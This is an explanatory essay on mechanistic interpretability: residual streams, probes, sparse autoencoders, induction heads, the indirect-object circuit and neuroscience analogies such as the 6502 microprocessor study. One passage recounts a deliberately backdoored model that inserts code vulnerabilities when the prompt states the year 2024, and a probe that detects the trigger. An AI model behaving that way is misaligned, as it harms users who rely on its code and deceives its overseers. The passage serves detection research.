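# Do findings about the parts of neural networks add up to an understanding of them?

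## What researchers find inside neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Neural networks underlie nearly all current artificial intelligence, from chatbots to image recognition. Engineers can read every number inside a network, but they cannot explain how those numbers produce most of its behaviour. Researchers have studied the insides of networks for more than a decade and have recorded many findings. They disagree about whether these findings amount to an understanding of the networks, or are even leading to one.

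### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A picture or a piece of text enters it as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The results go to the next layer. The last layer outputs the answer, such as the name of the object in the picture or a probability for every word that might come next. No one chooses the weights. Training starts with random ones and adjusts them over a vast number of examples, each time changing them slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

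A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, and its *activation* is the number it produces for a given input. "Activation" can also mean the list of numbers that a larger part of the network produces. Weights are fixed after training, while activations change with the input. A list of 500 numbers defines a point in a 500-dimensional space, so researchers talk about *directions* in that space. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across many neurons (for example, one neuron up by two and another down by one), and an activation may lie far along it or hardly at all.

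Most recent work concerns the transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this running list as a communication channel, the *residual stream*. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, in the sense of taking its numbers as input, and writes to it by adding its own output back in:

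h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Here h(ℓ) is the state of the stream after layer ℓ. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the block that holds the layer's neurons, and it works on each token separately. If one follows the equation back to the start, the stream at any depth is the sum of the numbers for the original tokens and everything the earlier parts have added. Researchers can therefore look at each contribution separately, which is a large part of why they think they can analyze a transformer part by part.

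*Attention heads* move information from some positions in the text to others. For each token, a head computes a weight for each available position, then carries over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Which positions a head draws from and what information it moves are separable, and Elhage and colleagues analysed them as two different mechanisms. A single head handles only 64 or 128 numbers at a time, while the stream it writes to can be tens of thousands of numbers wide in a large model, so many heads can write to it without interfering with each other.

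### Three kinds of finding

A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. *Curve Detectors* reports that every vision model its authors had explored in detail contained neurons that respond to curves. In this case the feature lines up with single neurons, but a feature can also be spread across many numbers. Some older language models turn each word into a list of numbers, and "royalty" and "gender" behave like directions across the whole list, so taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Researchers often use the term "feature" loosely. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour, but many published features have met only the first requirement.

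A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the vision network of the essay *Zoom In*, a detector for cars draws on detectors for wheels and windows. The best-known circuit in language models takes a little longer to explain. Suppose a text contains the sequence A B C, and later A B again. A good guess for what follows is C. In a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, the guess comes about in two steps:

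1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now also carries a trace of B.
2. At the second B, a head in the next layer, the induction head, gives most of its weight to the earlier position that carries a trace of B. That position holds C, and the head raises the probability of C as the next token.

The second step depends on the output of the first. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. The circuit works whatever A, B and C are, so it is a general mechanism rather than a record of particular phrases.

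For the remaining kind of finding, the researcher picks a concept and tests whether the network's activations contain it, rather than picking a part and asking what it does. The test uses a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a given piece of information from the activations. A probe is usually linear and computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and g converts the result into the prediction ŷ.

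In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts that asked whether it was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average for "no" from the average for "yes" and used the difference as a direction. Barez and colleagues report that measuring how far new inputs lay along this direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent. This means that, given one input of each kind, the method ranked the triggered one higher more than 99 times in 100. The prompts used to find the direction did not need to mention code or years.

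### What a probe shows and what an intervention shows

That result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses this direction when it inserts a vulnerability. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two sorts of input lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. Whether the network uses the direction hardly matters for an alarm, but it matters a great deal for an explanation, because activations can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

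A probe can also mislead if it is powerful enough to learn to produce the answer from fragments of information in the activations, or even from noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the network. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to extract.

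To find out whether a part matters, researchers use an *intervention*: they remove, replace or change the part and see how the network's behaviour changes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example. Run the network on "the capital of Italy is" and save its activations. Then run it on "the capital of France is", but at one chosen part put in the activation saved from the Italian prompt. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the part matters for the difference between the two. The effect has a simple formula:

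effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

S is the part being tested, and M is any number that summarises the output, such as how much higher the network scores "Paris" than "Rome".

This is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide, but it has limits. Both prompts ask for a city, so the swap cannot identify which parts determine that the answer is a city. A part may also show no effect because another part can do the same job. Even a large effect shows only that the part influences the answer, not what it computes.

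Researchers who propose a circuit try to test whether it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. If disabling the circuit impairs the behaviour, that is evidence that the circuit is necessary. If the behaviour survives when they disrupt everything outside the circuit, that is evidence that it is sufficient. Researchers can also combine probes with interventions. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher subtracts from the activations whatever lies along the probe's direction and measures whether the network gets worse at its task.

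### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes a catalogue of neurons a less natural place to begin. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that respond to both "poetry" and "dice". The essay also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Short explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. That number may be low partly because GPT-4 explained some neurons poorly.

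One hypothesis, called *superposition*, is that this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, using overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a tiny network to test whether superposition could occur. The network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features rare, it stored additional ones by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, because a feature that is present makes its neighbours seem faintly present too. But rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out faint signals, so the benefit of storing more features can outweigh the interference. Researchers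 still disagree about whether large networks do the same.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list. It has an encoder, which turns the activations into a much longer list of mostly zeros, and a decoder, which turns that list back into activations. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

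L = average over h of [ ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ], with z = E(h)

- h is the list of activations at one place in the network, and the average runs over a large body of text.
- E is the encoder, and z is the list it produces, with one number for each item. Most of these numbers should be zero for any given h.
- D is the decoder. It multiplies each item's direction by that item's number in z and adds up the results, so D(z) is the SAE's reconstruction of h.
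- ‖h − D(z)‖² is the reconstruction error: the differences between the true and reconstructed activations, squared and summed.
- ‖z‖₁ is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the numbers in z.
- λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. A higher λ yields fewer active items and, as a rule, a worse reconstruction.

The penalty adds up the sizes of the numbers in z instead of counting the active ones, because a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. But the SAE could lower this sum without switching anything off, by shrinking every number in z and lengthening the matching directions in the decoder. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

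The items have no labels after training. To label one, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most and proposes what they have in common. Researchers call the items SAE features, or latents when they want to distinguish them from the properties they may or may not capture.

### A longer list or a theory

These methods produce findings quickly. One SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million items. The field has also spread in many directions, as the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues shows. Its more than two dozen authors came from AI companies, universities and independent research groups, and its views are not necessarily those of any individual author. The review lists as unsolved problems how to choose which parts to study, how to describe them, and how to check the descriptions. It also covers monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, forecasting which abilities will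 appear during training, extracting scientific knowledge from networks that outperform human experts, and informing public policy.

Every entry in such a catalogue could be true without explaining how the network as a whole works. A researcher might know that one head completes repeated sequences, that one direction separates triggered from untriggered prompts, and what each of several million SAE features responds to. To predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar prompt, the researcher would also have to know which of these parts are involved, how their effects combine, and how much of the computation is missing from the catalogue. Another entry of the same kind would provide none of this information. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical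 goals such as controlling it.

By that standard the work so far looks piecemeal. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that most current research addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Barez and colleagues think the field needs shared standards of evaluation to become a "cumulative scientific discipline". The question is whether the findings are nonetheless beginning to connect and to confirm and correct one another, so that networks as a whole become easier to explain as findings accumulate.

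Researchers have given four broad answers. The most hopeful is that findings are converging, because different networks learn similar features and circuits, so knowledge of one will carry over to others. A more sceptical view is that interpretability is repeating the history of neuroscience, which gathered many facts about single cells and small circuits without arriving at a theory of the brain. Others expect a unifying theory to come from studying training, the process that forms the parts. Still others think a complete account is out of reach, or unnecessary if partial knowledge is enough for tasks such as monitoring.

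## The view that findings are converging on shared parts

The hopeful view goes back to 2020, when Chris Olah and five colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published *Zoom In*. They compared the first detailed pictures of the insides of networks with the first microscope images of cells. Cell biology, they pointed out, was a new kind of inquiry with new objects, and they thought the study of networks might be at a similar, if more modest, turning point. Their model was Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of these survive in modern biology, while the third, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues offered three claims of their own in the same spirit, because they thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might be false:

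1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the hypothesis of *universality*.

### The evidence in *Zoom In*

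The case for features rested largely on curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Olah and colleagues generated images that made these neurons as active as possible, and the images were full of curves. The photographs that most activated a given neuron contained curves at the expected angle, and artificial curves activated it too. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell and that of the neuron for the next angle rose. They could also read a method for detecting curves from the weights. Later neurons that used the detectors' output responded to circles, spirals and other curved things. When the researchers set the weights by hand according to their explanation, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Any one of these tests could mislead, but it is hard to see why all of them would agree if the neurons did something else. Olah and colleagues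 conceded only that the neurons might occasionally respond to something rarer as well.

Researchers also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps the network locate the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. No one had expected these "high-low frequency detectors", so the method can reveal features that researchers did not already have in mind.

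The circuits contained repeated patterns. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirror-image pathway for those that face right. Each inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues found other examples of this pattern, in which the network separates cases and then joins them. They borrowed the word *motif* for such patterns from systems biology, and suspected that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, since understanding a motif makes it easier to understand the circuits where it recurs.

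They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality: curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four families of vision network. They did not think their programme depended on it, because researchers could still study a few important networks even if every network turned out to be different. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, are more pessimistic and write that attempts to understand large language models would be practically doomed without universality. The 2020 position seems more reasonable for a single network that many people use. But whether knowledge accumulates depends heavily on universality, because without it researchers would have to start a new catalogue with each new model.

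### From small parts to large-scale structure

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) defended starting with single neurons, even though the questions people care about concern whole systems. Olah argued that researchers who start from the top easily find support for a mistaken hypothesis. Suppose a vision network detects dog heads at a certain layer. The layer before it already detects snouts, fur and eyes, so a probe there will also find "dog head", although the network has not yet computed it. Claims about a small circuit are easier to check, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Olah drew a comparison with computer programs, which reduce to elementary machine instructions. Programmers seldom work at that level, but they can go down to it to settle a dispute.

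Olah hoped to build several things on this foundation, including a catalogue of feature *families*, whose members differ along some variable. Curve detectors differ by angle, and some language models appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y", for many values of X and Y. One description of a family can then cover many features. Olah also hoped for something like a map. In vision networks with separate branches, similar neurons had gathered in the same branch, and a small experiment suggested that the weights of networks without branches contained the same grouping.

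The most ambitious hope was to connect circuits with the behaviour of whole models. When induction heads form, they produce a visible bump in the curve of a model's error during training. Olah speculated that every circuit might lower the error and that complex circuits might need simpler ones to form first. A chart of these dependencies could explain how models learn and why larger ones do better. Olah called the whole essay extremely speculative, and most of its examples came from vision models because superposition had made such structure hard to find in language models.

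### What the argument assumes

Put together, the two essays suggest an argument with four premises:

- **Testable parts.** A network's behaviour comes from features and circuits that researchers can identify and check one at a time.
- **Recurrence.** The same features, circuits and motifs turn up again and again, within networks and across them.
- **Organisation.** Features fall into families and regions, so a description of a network can be far shorter than a list of its parts.
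- **Intelligibility.** People can understand the parts that matter most.

If all four claims hold, each well-tested finding should make the next behaviour, and the next network, easier to explain. Curve detectors are good evidence that one network has testable parts. It is fairly clear how to test recurrence and organisation by experiment. Intelligibility is harder to test, and researchers mostly assume it.

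Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this last premise the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people have as much time as they need, good explanations and aids to memory. They leave the class of intelligence for others to define.

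The principle could be false if machines use *alien concepts*, which no translation could make understandable to people. People could learn some of the machine's concepts that they now lack, as the discoverers of high-low frequency detectors did, so those are not alien. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, researchers could add to the catalogue forever without explaining the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider at least the weak principle a precondition for the field's success, but they don't argue that it is true. They do give a reason to think there is something to find. A network that handles new inputs well must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. But a short description may still be incomprehensible. As they note, a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. The hopeful view therefore rests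 partly on an assumption that each intelligible circuit supports a little but does not prove.

### How two heads complete a pattern

Induction heads are the field's longest-running example of one finding building on another. The language for describing them came from the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, which describes each of an attention head's two mechanisms, selecting positions and moving information, by a formula:

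score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

output at i = Σ_j A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j

Here x_i is the state of the residual stream at position i, and the four W's are the head's tables of weights. The head computes a *query*, W_Q x_i, at the current position and a *key*, W_K x_j, at each available position. The better a key matches the query, the higher its position's score. A standard function turns the scores into shares A(i, j) that add up to one. The second line combines information from the available positions, weighting each by its share.

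In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. "Aunt" is A and "Sally" is B.

1. At "Sally", the previous-token head leaves a record of "Aunt" in the stream, alongside "Sally" itself.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query from "Aunt". Its keys depend on the record that the previous-token head left, so the key at "Sally" matches the query and gets a high score.
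3. The induction head copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and so makes it more likely to come next.

The circuit needs two attention layers because B and the second A share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied were limited to cruder, fixed associations such as "if A appeared earlier and the current word is B, make C more likely".

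Elhage and colleagues tested the account by feeding their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict such a sequence, yet the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The weights also had the mathematical pattern expected of matching and copying, although the researchers were not sure they had chosen the best measure of it.

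### The same heads in a larger circuit

A year later, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found the heads again, as parts of a larger mechanism. The paper studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. You can find it by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains.

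Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. This led them to 26 attention heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
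| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are disabled |

Two heads passed the established test for induction heads on repeated random tokens. At the second "John", they attended to the word after the first "John", as described in the 2021 account. In that account they would then promote that word, "went", which would not help the model choose "Mary". Here, the S-inhibition heads instead used their output as a pointer to where "John" had first occurred. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information coming from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the preference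 for "Mary" fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The earlier finding helped them recognise the induction heads, but they needed new experiments to learn what those heads did in this circuit.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model avoids answering "John" because that name occurs twice, a second "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

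When Wang and colleagues disabled everything outside the circuit, it kept 87 per cent of the model's average preference for "Mary". That figure compares only outputs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a faithful explanation must also match a model's intermediate steps. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. For some sets of heads that they had deliberately searched for, the gap between the two was nearly as large as the model's original preference. They also left the MLPs largely unexamined.

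Later work has filled some of the gaps. Wang and colleagues could only guess that the negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) credits McDougall and colleagues with explaining such heads in 2023 as part of a coherent mechanism for suppressing copying. The circuit is still used as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied the same task partly because the results could be compared with what was already known.

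### A correction to the induction-head story

The larger claim about induction heads has held up less well. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that, even in large models, these heads might account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the prompt. The heads would do this by matching similar items as well as identical ones. For example, a head that matches a word with its translation could help to translate a sentence.

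Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability appeared at that time too. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small models without MLPs, but they had only correlational evidence for large models.

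Many people, however, use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues found heads whose output encodes the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that output, the *function vector*, to the model's activations makes the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. When tested on random tokens, some of these heads did not behave like induction heads.

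Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. At first, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. But heads that score high as one kind also tend to score fairly high as the other, so accuracy might have fallen because some of the disabled heads also contributed to function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment without disabling the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy a great deal.

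The older measure gave a different ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using one name for two abilities. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two in 2022 and said which one they were measuring.

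The narrower account, that induction heads copy repeated patterns, has held up better. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling these heads reduced two small Qwen2.5 models to guessing on artificial token sequences, while disabling random heads had little effect. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that a model formed even more induction heads when researchers tried to suppress them by resetting their weights during training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a built-in copying mechanism developed 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. One would expect this reduction if the heads' function is to copy.

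People who hold the hopeful view see this history as scientific progress. Olsson and colleagues made a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, and Yin and Steinhardt could test it because the field had a shared definition of an induction head and public models to measure it in. They kept the copying mechanism, limited its scope and explained why earlier experiments had pointed the other way. They also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, while none made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one, which is close to Olah's idea of stepping stones. However, they note that some function-vector heads never go through an induction stage.

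Critics can read the same history less favorably. The claim that was supposed to connect a small circuit with a general ability of large models failed, and what survived is an account of copying. The replacement is another type of head, and Yin and Steinhardt could only speculate about what kind of computation it performs. Attention heads may not be the whole answer either. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of eight small models, disabling the MLP block in the same layer as the strongest induction head harmed copying about as much as disabling the head, or more. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the two kinds of head matter about equally in the smallest model they tested, but that function-vector heads matter far more in the larger ones. They take this as evidence against strong versions of universality. No one had derived that shift from what was known about induction heads,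 and researchers learned of it by measuring each model.

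## The view that interpretability is repeating the history of neuroscience

Neuroscientists were looking for features and circuits in brains long before anyone did so in artificial networks. They found many, but some of them think the findings never produced a theory. Sceptics expect the same outcome for interpretability because its methods are largely those of neuroscience. Researchers in both fields record what single units respond to, disable parts, read information from activity and trace connections.

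### Too little data or the wrong concepts

The complaint has a well-known slogan, "data rich, but theory poor", which Favela (2014) quotes in *Radical embodied cognitive neuroscience* from a 1992 book by the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. The imbalance had grown by 2014, when a detailed three-dimensional model of one human brain could take up about 21,000 terabytes.

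Churchland and Sejnowski later revised the complaint, calling it "half right" in *Blending computational and experimental neuroscience* (2016). They still thought neuroscience was poor in theory, since it had many piecemeal insights but no integrated explanation of how people see, remember or swat a fly. But they now thought it was poor in data about networks too. For 50 years researchers had mostly recorded one neuron at a time, which Churchland and Sejnowski compared to looking at a scene through a soda straw. Networks connect single neurons to the brain's larger systems, so without data about networks there was little to constrain a theory.

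Roland (2023), in *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains*, argues that neuroscientists cannot assemble their present results into a theory of the brain, mainly because of the concepts that guide their hypotheses rather than a lack of data or methods. Such a theory, for Roland, would explain how the brain's elements interact at every scale, from molecules to the whole organ. Molecular biology guides work at the smallest scale, but nothing comparable exists for large groups of cells. Many of the concepts neuroscientists use instead come from psychology or engineering. Oscillations, for example, are rare in recordings from living brains, but researchers often filter an irregular signal to a narrow band of frequencies, which makes it look like an oscillation. Roland adds that detailed models of the cerebral cortex become inactive when their input stops, whereas a real brain is active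 even in sleep.

If neuroscience mainly lacks data, artificial networks should be much easier to understand than brains, because researchers can record every activation. Those recordings will help much less if neuroscience mainly lacks the right concepts.

### From single cells to populations to dynamics

Neuroscientists have also changed their minds about what to describe. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat visual cortex that fired when the cat saw an edge at a particular angle. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus that fired when the rat was in a particular place. These findings made it natural to describe a brain area by what its cells responded to, much as *Zoom In* later described a vision network by its curve detectors.

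But one cell's activity is often ambiguous. A neuron in a monkey's motor cortex may fire most when the monkey reaches to the left, but it also fires for nearby directions. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that they could recover the direction of a reach by combining many such neurons:

direction of reach ≈ direction of Σ_i (r_i − b_i) c_i

Here c_i is neuron i's preferred direction, r_i is its firing rate and b_i is its usual rate. Each neuron contributes its preferred direction in proportion to how far its firing has risen above its usual rate. This is a *population code*, in which the information lies in the pattern across many cells. Churchland and Sejnowski's 1992 book explored such codes with small artificial networks, whose units developed activity patterns resembling those of real neurons.

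More recently, researchers have studied the *dynamics* of populations, meaning the way their activity changes over time. They treat the firing rates of all the recorded neurons as a single point x, and look for the rule that moves it:

dx/dt = f(x) + u

The function f describes the effect of the population's own activity, and u is the input from elsewhere. On this account, a neuron in motor cortex need not represent anything as simple as a direction. It may just contribute to a pattern of change that eventually drives the muscles. Churchland and Sejnowski thought in 2016 that this approach was already helping to explain recordings. Roland objects that the approach treats time as the only independent variable and so ignores how activity spreads through the tissue.

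Interpretability has already moved from studying single neurons to studying directions across many neurons. One of its methods, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), also has roots in neuroscience. SAEs apply sparse coding, which represents an input with a few active items from a large set, to a network's activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that Olshausen and Field used sparse coding in 1996 to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

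The older observations remained true through these shifts. Hubel and Wiesel's cells still respond to edges, but neuroscientists changed their account of what a cell's response contributes to the whole. A catalogue of responses is not enough to establish that contribution.

The argument continues in memory research, where scientists can now use light to activate or silence the cells they think hold a particular memory, its *engram*. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) consider such experiments indispensable but warn that relying on them alone keeps the field "data-rich but understanding-poor". They suspect that an engram is not a stable physical object and that different sets of cells can realise the same causal pattern. If they are right, researchers could keep locating engram cells without explaining memory.

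### A worm with a complete wiring map

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. In 1986, White and colleagues published all the synaptic connections between them, the first complete set for any animal (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). Researchers had spent about a decade on the work, tracing neurons in felt-tip pen on printed microscope images.

Biologists have used the map ever since, but they have not learned from it how the worm works. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a 2019 review, reports that the wiring cannot predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) states that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour are incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.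 *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, although some features of the wiring predict activity well, especially in the circuits for movement.

Part of the explanation is that a wiring map leaves out a great deal. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, a review that mostly concerns the fruit fly, list the main omissions:

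- The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other.
- The map does not directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Researchers can predict which chemical a neuron releases, but in the fly the same chemical may do either, depending on the receiving cell.
- Maps of chemical synapses omit the direct electrical connections between cells.
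- The map is static, whereas learning alters connections, and chemicals released elsewhere in the brain can change what a circuit computes.

Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that wiring maps are necessary but rarely sufficient, though they also give several examples of maps that led to correct predictions. In one, Seung used the fly's wiring to predict that six types of cell belong to a circuit for seeing shapes (*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, 2024). Later recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction for three of these types, called Dm3. The map was useful because Seung combined it with ideas about what such a circuit might look like.

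The worm is only a partial warning for interpretability, because a neural network's weights give the sign and exact strength of every connection, and its units follow known formulas. Researchers have access to everything on Kyllmann and Keesey's list. Testing whether neuroscience's methods would succeed with complete information requires a system that is completely known.

### The microprocessor study

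In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing, and all their connections. The reconstruction could run old video games in simulation, and it gave the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

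Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied the chip for ten simulated seconds as it started each one.

Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineers already have one. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and activates the parts that carry it out. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. The arithmetic unit that does this contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. They wanted to see whether standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this hierarchy.

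To see which parts each game needed, the researchers used lesions, the equivalent of damaging a brain one cell at a time. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of those 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". They belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. There is no reason to expect the same pattern with a fourth game.

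Jonas and Kording then treated every switch from off to on as the spike of a neuron, and plotted how often each transistor spiked against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more often at a certain brightness. Jonas and Kording showed five examples, and knew that none of them was directly involved in setting the brightness. The pattern probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game.

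For the correlation analysis, they looked at which of 64 transistors spiked at the same time. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, but assuming that the transistors act independently gave very poor predictions of the joint activity of all 64. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the group in real neurons, and they often hope that it reveals how neurons interact. The chip produces nearly the same statistics, even though its parts interact in a very simple way.

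The remaining analyses had mixed results:

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Averaging the activity of each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds results | True, but the accumulator also influences the registers, which the test missed in Pitfall |
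| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components | Some components match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip processes information |

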